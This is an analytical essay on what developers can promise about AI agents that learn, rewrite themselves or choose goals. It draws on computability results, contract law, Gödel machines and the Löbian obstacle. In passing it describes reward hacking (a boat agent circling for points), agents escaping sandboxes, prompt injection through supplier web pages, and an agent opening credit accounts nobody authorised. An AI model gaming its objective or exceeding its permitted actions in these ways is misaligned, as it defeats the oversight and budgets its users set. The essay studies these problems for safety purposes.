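# Can bounded behaviour be promised for AI systems that learn, modify themselves or choose their own goals?

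## What it means to promise how an AI system will behave

A guarantee about an AI system is a statement by its developer or seller about what the system will do, or will never do, once other people rely on it. Software makers have long given such guarantees for programs with one fixed job. Developers now also sell systems that plan their own steps, keep notes from one job to the next and sometimes rewrite their own code, and it is much less clear what anyone can promise about those. A mathematician and a computer engineer argued over this question in the journal *Science* in 1960, before these products existed. How much a developer can guarantee depends on what the system can change about itself and on the kind of promise the developer gives.

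An accounts department might buy two AI systems, an invoice reader and a purchasing agent. The invoice reader takes a scanned invoice and returns five fields: supplier, invoice number, date, amount and currency. The purchasing agent gets a monthly budget of $500, a web browser, a memory, and the instruction to keep the office stocked with supplies.

The invoice reader is a fixed-scope tool: its makers set its task, inputs and possible outputs before release, and these do not change afterwards. It will make mistakes. It may read a 1 as a 7, which can be expensive if a payment system acts on the figure without a check. But every possible mistake is a wrong or missing entry in one of five fields. A tester can run a few thousand invoices through it and count the errors, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any output that is not five fields in the right format.

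The purchasing agent is an autonomous agent, meaning that it chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal, using tools and reacting to what it finds. Suppose it is looking for printer paper. The cheapest shop sells only to account holders, so opening an account becomes a subgoal. The form requires a company registration number, so finding the number becomes another. Then a banner offers 20% off with a yearly subscription, and whether the agent subscribes depends partly on the banner's wording, which nobody at the developer has seen. None of these steps appears in the instruction, and nobody could list all the possibilities beforehand. With only ten possible actions at each step, a run of twenty steps can unfold in 10²⁰ ways, even without counting the different pages the agent might meet.

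Jilk (2016) formalises the difference in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. An agent works in cycles, and in cycle *k* a policy *p* picks the action *yₖ* based on everything the agent has done and perceived so far: *yₖ = p(y₁x₁ … yₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁)*. The invoice reader needs only *y = f(x)*, with one invoice in and one record out. One can check the reader by sampling invoices, but checking the agent requires reasoning about an unlimited number of possible histories.

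### Where change gets in

Most present-day agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary code gathers the instructions, the relevant notes from memory and the record of the run so far, and sends them to the model. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as opening a web page. The code carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply from the model indicates that the job is finished.

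| Part | In the purchasing agent | What can change it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn the text so far into the next piece of text | Further training, or a switch to a newer model |
| Instructions | "Keep the office in supplies", plus the developer's standing rules | The developer, the customer, or the agent if it can write to the file |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers, prices and past orders | The agent, in ordinary use |
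| Tools | The browser and the payment form | Whoever runs the websites and services behind them |
| Surrounding code | The loop, and any checks on payments | Updates from the developer, or the agent if it can edit code |

An agent's behaviour is harder to promise if the agent can learn after release, modify itself or select its own goals. A system learns after release when experience it gathers in use changes its behaviour, whether the change is stored in its weights or its memory. It modifies itself when it changes its own weights, code, instructions or learning procedure, or builds its successor. It selects goals when it decides what to pursue, from the subgoals of a set task to the task itself. Goal selection needs no change to any stored part of the system, because the model can form a new subgoal during a single run.

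AI systems differ in how far they can learn, modify themselves or choose their own goals. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, distinguishes systems that have no memory and start afresh with each input, systems in which a fixed algorithm alters the learned weights or rules, and systems that can modify any part of their own code. Few working systems had the last ability when the paper was written, because such systems become very unstable. The paper also raises the question of who can change a system's goals and how, including which orders a digital assistant may take and from whom. This question matters in practice for the purchasing agent, because a supplier's web page can contain a sentence phrased as an instruction, which reaches the model as text through the same channel as the customer's order.

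An AI system's behaviour can change after release even if its model's weights do not. Developers often point out that the weights are fixed, which is true of many products, but an agent can also act on notes it has saved. For example, an agent that buys paper might note in March that one supplier delivered late, read the note in April, and pay a competitor 15% more for the same paper for the rest of the year. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that even a system without a memory can be affected by its past actions, because its environment can keep a record of them. A half-filled basket on a shop's website is one such record.

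In a properly frozen system, the weights, code, memory and instructions all stay the same. This fixes Jilk's policy *p* but not the histories that *p* will encounter, so a frozen purchasing agent can still do something new when it finds something new on the web. Freezing does ensure that the system tested is the same one used later. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a modification made just before deployment can void all the effort that went into validation, citing OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 as an example. They do not conclude that developers should forbid learning outside the laboratory, which would make many applications impossible, including personal assistants.

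### Intentions, actions and outcomes

A seller of the purchasing agent might promise that the agent aims to save the company money, that it never submits a payment that would take the month's total above $500, or that the office will not run out of paper or overpay for it. The first promise is about an intention, the second about an action and the third about an outcome, and the seller could keep any one of them while breaking the others. An agent that aims to save money can misread a price and overpay. One that stays within the $500 limit can spend it all on toner the office can't use, leaving nothing for paper.

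Jilk complains that writing on AI safety shifts between these levels, and he shows that a proof about an agent's intentions may guarantee nothing about its actions. Suppose a component inside an agent has only two outputs, "I will choose a good action" and "I will choose a bad action", and a developer builds it to always give the first. The developer can easily prove that it does, and can then claim that the agent has provably good intentions, but the code outside the component decides what the agent does. Real designs are less crude. Some put an abstract decision module in the middle, verify its logic, and leave perception and action to other software. Jilk argues that they make verification manageable by leaving out the hard part. A rule such as "never kill a human" needs a model of what counts as killing. A list of weapons and poisons will always be incomplete, and a rule against causing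 a death leaves the same difficulty in defining "cause".

Outcomes are hard for a different reason, which is that predicting an action's consequences requires a model of the world and, where people are involved, of their psychology. Without such a model, a rule can apply only as far as the interface where the computer's outputs leave for the outside world. For the purchasing agent, that is the moment when it submits a payment form. A bound, meaning a limit precise enough that one could tell when the system crossed it, is easiest to state at this interface. For example, "Total payments in a calendar month do not exceed $500" is a bound, but "The agent spends sensibly" is too vague to be one.

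When an agent chooses its own goals, developers may be unable to list the actions it may need. A list of permitted actions then either cripples the agent or leaves gaps, so developers are tempted to promise good character instead, which is what outsiders are least able to check. Jilk proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent always keeps to a given set of rules, and he wants developers of general AI to stop using the language of certainty altogether. His argument concerns certainty and systems meant for any environment, and he allows that the same verification methods may work in narrow domains. He also argues that developers must redo a proof every time the code is modified, and that the proof for a system that learns must cover all the histories it might learn from.

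### Promises of result and promises of best efforts

Contract lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts, and AI developers' statements often blur the two. The distinction appears in Article 5.1.4 of the Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a model set of rules from the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law that parties to a contract can adopt (UNIDROIT, 2016). A party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

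The official comments in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* illustrate this with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items within a year but sells only 13,000, so it has failed to perform, however hard it worked. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales. It must provide the advertising, customer visits and service that a reasonable distributor would, and if it does, it has kept its promise even if sales stay flat. A highly specialised firm must meet a higher standard of effort than an unsophisticated one.

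A promise of result is a commitment that a stated behaviour or outcome will occur, and a developer who makes one breaks it if the result does not occur, however much care the developer took. A promise of best efforts is a commitment to take stated precautions, and taking them fulfils it even if the result does not occur. Contract law allows a narrow exception to a promise of result. Article 7.1.7 of the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts excuses a party that proves that an impediment beyond its control prevented performance, and that it could not reasonably have been expected to take the impediment into account. A developer who sells a system on its ability to learn would struggle to use that excuse when the system learns something unwelcome.

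Contracts do not always make clear which kind of promise a party gave. Article 5.1.5 lists factors that help to decide: the wording, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The comments on risk are the most useful here, and they give the example of a space agency that undertakes to put a telecommunications satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed. Nobody can expect the agency to guarantee success, so it owes only the diligence that the present state of technology calls for. By contrast, a seller who promises to deliver 20 tons of steel on 30 June owes the delivery itself, not just diligence in attempting it.

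The invoice reader's makers can offer either kind of promise, depending on the claim. They can promise the result that every output has five fields, since a simple check enforces it. A promise to read every invoice without error is closer to the satellite example. The purchasing agent raises a further difficulty. The 22% figure helps predict the next launch because the next rocket resembles the previous ones, but an agent that has rewritten its notes or code since the last count is partly a different system, so its record of failures describes a predecessor. The test in Article 5.1.5 uses the risk normally involved, and after enough change there may be no relevant record from which to estimate that risk.

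The customer's influence also favours a promise of best efforts. In the comments' example, a company that trains another firm's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, because that depends on the engineers' competence and attention. Similarly, the purchasing agent's customer writes the instruction, opens or closes accounts and decides what the agent may read, so the developer can fairly decline to guarantee the results of those choices.

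A seller can make different kinds of promise about different parts of a product. Unilex gives the example of a firm that repairs a machine and owes best efforts on the quality of the repair in general, but a definite result on the replacement of certain spare parts. The seller of the purchasing agent could similarly promise a result on the spending limit, which the payment card can enforce whatever the agent decides, and best efforts on value for money. The Principles are written for commercial contracts and leave consumer transactions aside, and many of the public commitments that AI companies make are not contracts at all, but the same terms can still describe them.

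### The quarrel of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the public had a false sense of security about automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected both the public's assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put into it and the inference that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction.

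Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. Simple game-playing machines score each possible move by giving fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. The learning program periodically reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that makers do not have completely effective control over such machines, even though the list of factors the machines weigh is fixed. He ranked machines in levels, starting with those that follow a set policy, then those whose policy improves with learning, and so on upwards with no foreseeable limit.

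Wiener granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour. He worried that they might understand it too late. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has grasped how it did so, and criticism after the event prevents nothing. In one of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Being able to stop a machine is of little use to someone who does not know when to stop it. Wiener wrote that if people start a process they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

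Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

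Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel's was where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener's was whether anyone knows in time what that behaviour will be. The rules of chess define every possible game, but someone who has learned them still cannot say how tomorrow's game will go. A promise requires foresight, so Wiener's question is the relevant one, and Samuel concedes, in his phrase about subsidiary intentions, that machines form the subgoals that cause the trouble. His position has also weakened as the technology has changed. The programmer of a checkers machine chose the factors it weighed. The developers of a language model choose the data and the training procedure, but no one wrote down the rules by which the model then derives its subgoals.

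Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) pointed out that Wiener had badly underestimated in 1952 what computers would do, and judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". That judgment is reasonable for the first two decades, but it concerns how much harm computers had done and does not address the point about foresight.

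In 1950, Alan Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Testing likewise lets people predict a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. These predictions can be quite good for a frozen system, but they get worse if the system keeps learning after testing ends.

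In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn in use can create a moral and legal "responsibility gap". People ordinarily hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because that person could foresee and control what it would do. With learning machines, Matthias argued, sometimes nobody has enough foresight or control to be blamed fairly, so society must either do without such machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility cannot close. The distinction from contract law suggests a partial reply. A party can promise a result it does not control, as an insurer does, and pay if the result fails. Product liability law can likewise make a producer bear the cost of a defect even if the producer was not careless. These arrangements settle who bears the loss, but they give the customer no better reason to expect that the agent will behave.

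### Narrower systems, or better supervision

One response is to avoid building systems whose behaviour is hard to promise. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that writers on advanced AI have wrongly pictured it as a single mind with goals of its own. He proposes thinking of AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task. He gives language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. In his view, agents are one class of product among others, and are neither necessary for progress nor its natural source.

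Drexler's proposal treats learning, self-modification and goals separately. Drexler thinks learning can be separated from competence, so a developer can gather experience centrally and release a competent system that does not keep learning. New capabilities can come from a research process that AI increasingly automates, so they do not require systems to modify themselves. He expects strongly self-modifying agents to lose their practical value even as they become easier to build. A system can also know a great deal about the world and still have a bounded task. Under this plan, the office would buy an invoice reader, a price comparer and an order form, and a person would connect them.

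Drexler grants that the services model brings ample risks, that it mitigates the problem of controlling general agents without solving it, and that the conditions under which a collection of services starts to behave like an agent need more study. The last point matters a good deal for promises, because a bound on each service does not yet bound what ten of them do when software passes results from one to the next. The purchasing agent is roughly such a collection, with a model, a browser and a payment form running in a loop, and customers have turned out to want systems that work this way.

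The journalist Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that delegating to someone whose aims may differ from one's own is an old problem, and that the methods firms use with employees will mostly work with AI agents. He is replying to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition may force organisations to cut back on expensive human checks.

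Lee's own experience bears out part of the warning. When he tried Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, it asked his permission before risky commands. He often did not understand the requests, grew tired of them, and began approving everything. He was reassured instead by the fact that the agent could touch only the files in its working directory. Other programming agents run in a separate virtual machine in the cloud, a sandbox that is supposed to keep them from affecting anything else. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, by which an employee gets a key to one office and not to the whole building. Lee thinks the principle suits software better than people, because a company can start a fresh copy of the agent for each task, give it exactly what the task needs, and delete it if the work is poor. The code then goes through the usual automatic tests, review by an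 experienced programmer, and gradual release, perhaps to one percent of users at first. A version history lets the company undo a bad change.

He allows that agents may cause harm, because he expects some organisations to supervise badly and a period of trial and error. In the terms used above, he recommends a promise of best efforts about the agent and something nearer to a promise of result about its surroundings. This division is sensible, and it doesn't require insight into the agent's intentions. But it does depend on the sandbox holding, and the comparison with a locked office is weaker if the agent is unusually good at getting past security. Using fresh copies also loses the memory that makes an agent useful over months.

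The method works best where the product can be inspected before it takes effect. Code can wait until someone has read it, but a payment or an agreement to a supplier's terms takes effect as soon as the agent makes it. The company could have its purchasing agent fill the basket and an employee place the order. It would then have something close to one of Drexler's bounded services, but it would still need the employee's attention, which it had bought the agent to save.

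## Why no general test can certify an agent's conduct in advance

Before paying for the purchasing agent, the accounts department might want a program that reads the agent's code and weights and reports whether the agent will ever spend more than $500 in a month. A buyer could run this program on every agent on the market and accept only those that pass. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no such program can always finish and be right about every agent. The proof is short, and people often overstate what it proves.

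### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever finish. Running the program settles the question only if it finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can answer the question correctly for every program. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "never stops". The method would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable, meaning that no procedure that always finishes can answer it correctly in every case.

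In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never sends a payment above $500". Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

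Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to the containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They suppose that a function *Harm(R, D)* can report whether program *R*, run on data *D*, will harm people. They then construct a program, *HaltHarm*, that runs any chosen program *T* on an input *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and afterwards carries out a harmful act. *HaltHarm* does harm exactly when *T* finishes, so applying *Harm* to it would reveal whether *T* finishes. That would solve the halting problem for every *T*, which is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

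To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, on data as complex as the state of the world. Simulating any program does not require great intelligence. An ordinary programming agent that writes and runs code already comes close, limited only by memory and time.

### Jilk's proof for agents

In Jilk's proof, an agent's policy maps each history, the record of what the agent has done and perceived so far, to an action. A rulebook is a set *G* of good histories within the set *H* of all possible histories. An agent passes if, from every good history, its next action leads to another good history, whatever it then perceives.

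The proof requires the rulebook to be non-trivial and viable. Non-trivial means that some histories are good and some are not. Viable means that the empty history, before the agent has done anything, is good, and that every good history has some good continuation. Without viability, an agent could reach a position in which every available action breaks the rules.

1. A computer carries out the agent's policy, so the policy is a computable function, and Rice's theorem applies to properties of such functions.
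2. Because the rulebook is viable, one can describe a policy that always picks a good action. This policy passes. Under the $500 rule, a policy of never submitting a payment form would do.
3. Because the rulebook is non-trivial, at least one history is bad. Tracing it back towards the empty history, which is good, must reveal a step from good to bad. One can describe a policy that takes this step, such as buying $501 of toner on the first day, and this policy fails.
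4. Some policies therefore pass and others fail, which makes passing a non-trivial property of behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide it for every agent.

Jilk's definition of "viable" is slightly too weak for step 2. It requires only that some action be good for each thing the agent might perceive next, but the agent has to act before it perceives. The rule "call every coin toss correctly" satisfies the definition, since one of the two calls will be right. Yet no agent can be sure of keeping this rule, so a checker could answer "fails" for every agent and always be correct. The proof works if nothing the agent perceives after an action can change whether the action was good, and if a computer can tell good histories from bad ones. Jilk defines the first condition but leaves it out of his theorem. The spending limit satisfies both, because a payment that breaks the limit does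 so whatever the shop replies.

### What a developer can still prove

These results rule out a single procedure that always finishes, is always right and covers every agent, but a proof about one particular agent may still be possible. Jilk's example is an agent that outputs no actions, which trivially keeps to the rules. A slightly more useful agent, whose code can only order one $20 box of paper a month, is almost as easy to prove safe.

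The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, says press coverage of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper missed this distinction. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the result to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also rejects the assumption about simulating any program, since developers could build an advanced AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This reply is fair for AI in general but less reassuring for programming agents, whose job is to run code that nobody has seen beforehand.

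A developer can also use a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which cases such a checker cannot settle. For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe program. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, although no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. For a duty such as "eventually answer every customer", no method can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every violation.

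In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases, where a checker has to answer "unknown", were rare and came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. Commercial agents are not much like random programs, so the simulations do not give a failure rate for them. But the results suggest that the difficulty matters most when a person or a capable agent is trying to get past the check.

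A buyer can refuse any agent that gets an "unknown", but this turns away some good ones. The alternative is a checker that always answers and is occasionally wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues also allow for this, noting that the error rate could be arbitrarily small but not zero. The 2016 version of their paper does not include this concession.

### Learning, successors and a filter on actions

A proof about an agent must still hold after the agent changes. Jilk compares the task with verifying a microprocessor, which is laborious even though engineers have built processors before and can decide early what a new one should do. Developers of general AI keep revising the design, so they would often have to redo the proof. For the purchasing agent, a proof that allows for learning would also have to cover any note the agent could write about any supplier, including notes based on web pages that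 do not exist yet.

An agent that builds its own successor creates a further problem, because its rules must permit only successors that will also behave well. Applying those rules requires deciding which successors will behave well, which is the same undecidable question, so no computer can apply them reliably.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to modification. He proves that, for certain modification rules, no procedure can decide for every system whether a change alters its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can hold a lasting certificate. This goes too far, because his proof covers only rules that turn at least one safe system unsafe. In his own example, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the modification always destroys this property, so the outcome for a safe system is predictable. Other rules do make prediction impossible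 in general, but a developer can choose the rule, for instance by adding a check that rejects changes without a proof.

Jilk's most practical suggestion, which doesn't require predicting the agent, is a filter he calls a "deontological governor", placed at the last step before an action leaves the computer. Given the history and a proposed action, the filter lets the action through if the resulting history is good and otherwise substitutes a permitted action. For the purchasing agent, it would add up the month's payments and block any that took the total above $500. A developer needs to verify the filter only once, and the proof stays valid while the agent learns.

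For the filter to work, a computer must be able to apply its rules, and the developer must revise them whenever the agent gains a new kind of input or output, such as the ability to buy on credit. The rules must also forbid tampering with the filter. Successors could carry the same filter, but they would then need the same inputs and outputs as the original. Jilk is also unsure whether a computer could always tell which actions amount to installing the filter.

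Even a perfect filter controls only an AI's actions, not their outcomes. Jilk thinks that guaranteeing outcomes is hopeless in general, because the necessary models of the world are too weak. Even when the physical laws are known, as they are for three bodies moving under gravity, they allow only limited prediction, and models of human behaviour are much worse. He points out that a microprocessor's specification does not ensure that people will use it only to build good AI.

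Jilk's case against words like "guarantee" and "prove" is sound for outcomes, but his own filter is a good reason to keep using them for actions. If the filter's code is correct and the hardware works, the $500 limit is as certain as engineering can make it. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because a seller needs a proof about one filter, not a test for all agents. A better rule would be to use "guarantee" only when stating the bound and where the system enforces it.

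### Systems made to halt

The undecidability results depend on programs that may run forever. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose ruling such programs out. They would start from a few operations with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with that property. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a standard neural network multiplies, adds and applies fixed functions, all of which finish, so a network with a finite number of layers always halts.

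If a network always halts and its input is *L* bits long, whether all its outputs are acceptable is decidable, because a tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" function mark each output as acceptable or not. But a page of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each has 16,000 bits, so there are more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible pages. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checking is intractable. They mention a quicker method that checks regions of inputs rather than single inputs, and then suggest running the judge during use and replacing any output it rejects. This is close to Jilk's filter, and someone still has to write the judge. If the judge is itself a trained network, the guarantee depends on how reliably that network judges outputs.

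No general test can always determine whether a program will break a prohibition much faster than running the program would. Pérez-Acle considers programs with a time limit, for which running the program to the limit always settles whether it breaks a prohibition in that time. For any checker meant to give the answer sooner by analysing the code, he constructs a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any checker that gives an answer well before the limit is wrong about this program. A checker that always finishes well before the limit must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

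Building a trained network from proven parts also fails to guarantee good conduct. The whole network will halt if its parts do, but its additions and multiplications work just as correctly when it recommends a fraudulent supplier. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. A final function can force this number to lie between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are, so a developer can promise that range. But whether a picture that scores 0.9 shows a cat depends on training.

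An agent runs the model in a loop, which can undo the guarantee. Each reply ends, but the run as a whole may not, and the judge has assessed only single replies. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the run after a set number of steps. Saved notes complicate this, because a purchasing agent that starts afresh each month but reads its old notes is in effect continuing one long run. Gumbau Mezquita similarly objects that a certificate for one finite system does not cover the finite system it becomes next. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but does not make it aligned, which is a more modest claim than their paper's title makes.

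### The gap between the intended and the learned objective

A developer might hope to get good conduct from training instead of proving it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never quite delivers the objective the developer set, even in a network that halts and no longer changes. Let *L* be the average error over the cases a system will meet in use, *f\** the best possible function, and *f̂* the function that training produces. Then:

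*L(f̂) − L(f\*) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error*

Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because developers train on a limited sample of cases. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best weights for that sample. These errors can partly offset one another, since stopping early sometimes improves performance on new cases. But they would total exactly zero only if training found a best possible function.

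Estimation error causes the most trouble for promises about behaviour, because it can go unnoticed until conditions change. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that learned to associate insects with leaves and may fail when insects appear against other backgrounds. Similarly, an invoice reader trained on invoices with the date at the top right might read whatever appears there as the date.

The objective a developer trains an agent on is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for points learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race. So a seller who says "we trained the agent to respect the budget" is describing a precaution. That can support a promise of best efforts, but not a promise that the agent will stay within the budget.

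Even an invoice reader that misreads one invoice in a million has a gap, so showing that a gap exists does little to establish its size. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that optimising a stand-in hard enough will plausibly lead to worse results on the real goal, a form of Goodhart's law. The mathematical results they rely on support this only in some cases. Optimisation keeps helping if extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme discrepancies between the goal and the stand-in, but it can do harm if the discrepancies are more common. These results cover particular families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues concede that nobody can tell in advance which case applies to a real system. Their call for a limit on optimisation therefore depends on a judgment about which case is more likely.

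Learning after release may widen the gap, because a system can alter the cases it will later learn from. A recommendation system, for example, changes its users' tastes. Maier and colleagues leave this effect out of their main argument because research on it is still preliminary.

### Foreseeing the win without the moves

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any person, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that a person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent. But predicting the decisions doesn't establish equal intelligence, because a person could predict a decision by running a copy of the system on the same input, without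 being able to reach that decision unaided.

Yampolskiy's examples from games are more convincing. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make on a given turn, but they could foresee that it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes in this way, and that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He concludes that AI can be made safer but not completely safe.

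It hardly matters that nobody can foresee a chess program's moves, because the program can make only legal ones and an unexpected move does no harm outside the game. For agents that act in the world, Yampolskiy warns that most paths to a desirable result are undesirable or unsafe. The accounts department might correctly predict that the agent will get paper for the office, but not that it will open a credit account in the company's name to do so. If the agent also chooses its own goals, the department may not even know which outcome to expect.

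## What has been proved about systems that rewrite themselves

A developer can get round undecidability by letting a system change itself only when it has proved that the change is good. Such a system misses good changes that it cannot prove are good, but it makes no bad ones as long as its axioms are true and "good" means what the developer intends. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out this design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

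### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine assumes are true. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. This might be the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

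The proof searcher works through pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the machine and a candidate proof. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

*utility of running the rewrite now > utility of continuing to search*

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proves that a rewrite chosen in this way is better than waiting for any alternative, because the machine has to compare it with continuing to search, and that option includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating either one. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time it takes to install the change.

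The theorem holds for any utility function that a designer can write as a formula, as long as the axioms are consistent. But it concerns expected utility, which can rise even as safety falls. Suppose the purchasing agent were a Gödel machine whose utility is the money it saves, minus $10,000 for each month in which it spends more than $500. A rewrite that saves another $30 a month but raises the monthly chance of overspending by 0.2 percentage points costs $20 a month in expected penalties, so expected utility rises by $10 a month. If the machine can prove these figures, and that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, it will make the rewrite. The developer could also require a proof that monthly spending stays within $500, but Schmidhuber's theorem does not cover that requirement.

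The axioms can also be consistent and false. If one of them states that no supplier raises its prices by more than 10% a year, the machine may correctly prove from the axioms that a rewrite is useful and then lose money on it. The design also does not protect the requirement for proof. In a later overview, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be optimal. After such a rewrite, the machine may keep changing without proving anything.

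Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, which puts some improvements beyond the machine's reach. Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, or cannot prove with the time and memory it has. He also grants that, on a strict reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements might be provable. He replies that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events. That is a fair reply in principle, but it does not show that useful proofs are short enough to find. Later self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving their value.

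### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that rewrites its own reasoning has to decide whether to rely on the new version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that this is hard for an agent that relies on proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to mean that an agent creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The difficulty is showing that later versions keep the original goal.

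Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Agent A could build agent B, which has the same axioms and rule but finds proofs faster.

1. A cannot check B's future actions one by one. B is worth building because it will find actions that A has not found, so A needs a general argument that whatever B does will be safe.
2. By reading B's code, A can prove that B will take an action only after finding a proof from T that the action is safe.
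3. To conclude that the action really is safe, A also needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", and needs it for every action B might take.
4. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves X, then X" only if T can already prove X.
5. A can therefore prove the statement in step 3 for "spend the year's budget on toner" only if T already proves that spending the year's budget on toner is safe. To have the statement for every action, A would need axioms that prove every action safe, and then a proof of safety would be worthless.

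Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X", and let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then X". If T proved S, it would also prove that it proves S, and the two together would give a proof of X. By the starting assumption, X would then be true. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then X", which is S. Since T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and therefore proves X.

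B may still be safe. If B hands over a finished proof, A can check it line by line and reach the same conclusion. The difficulty arises when A has to approve B before B has found its proofs. The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty. Schmidhuber argues that proving one rewrite useful automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. His conclusion holds whenever the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem makes the proof harder to find if the new version will keep trusting proofs from the same axioms.

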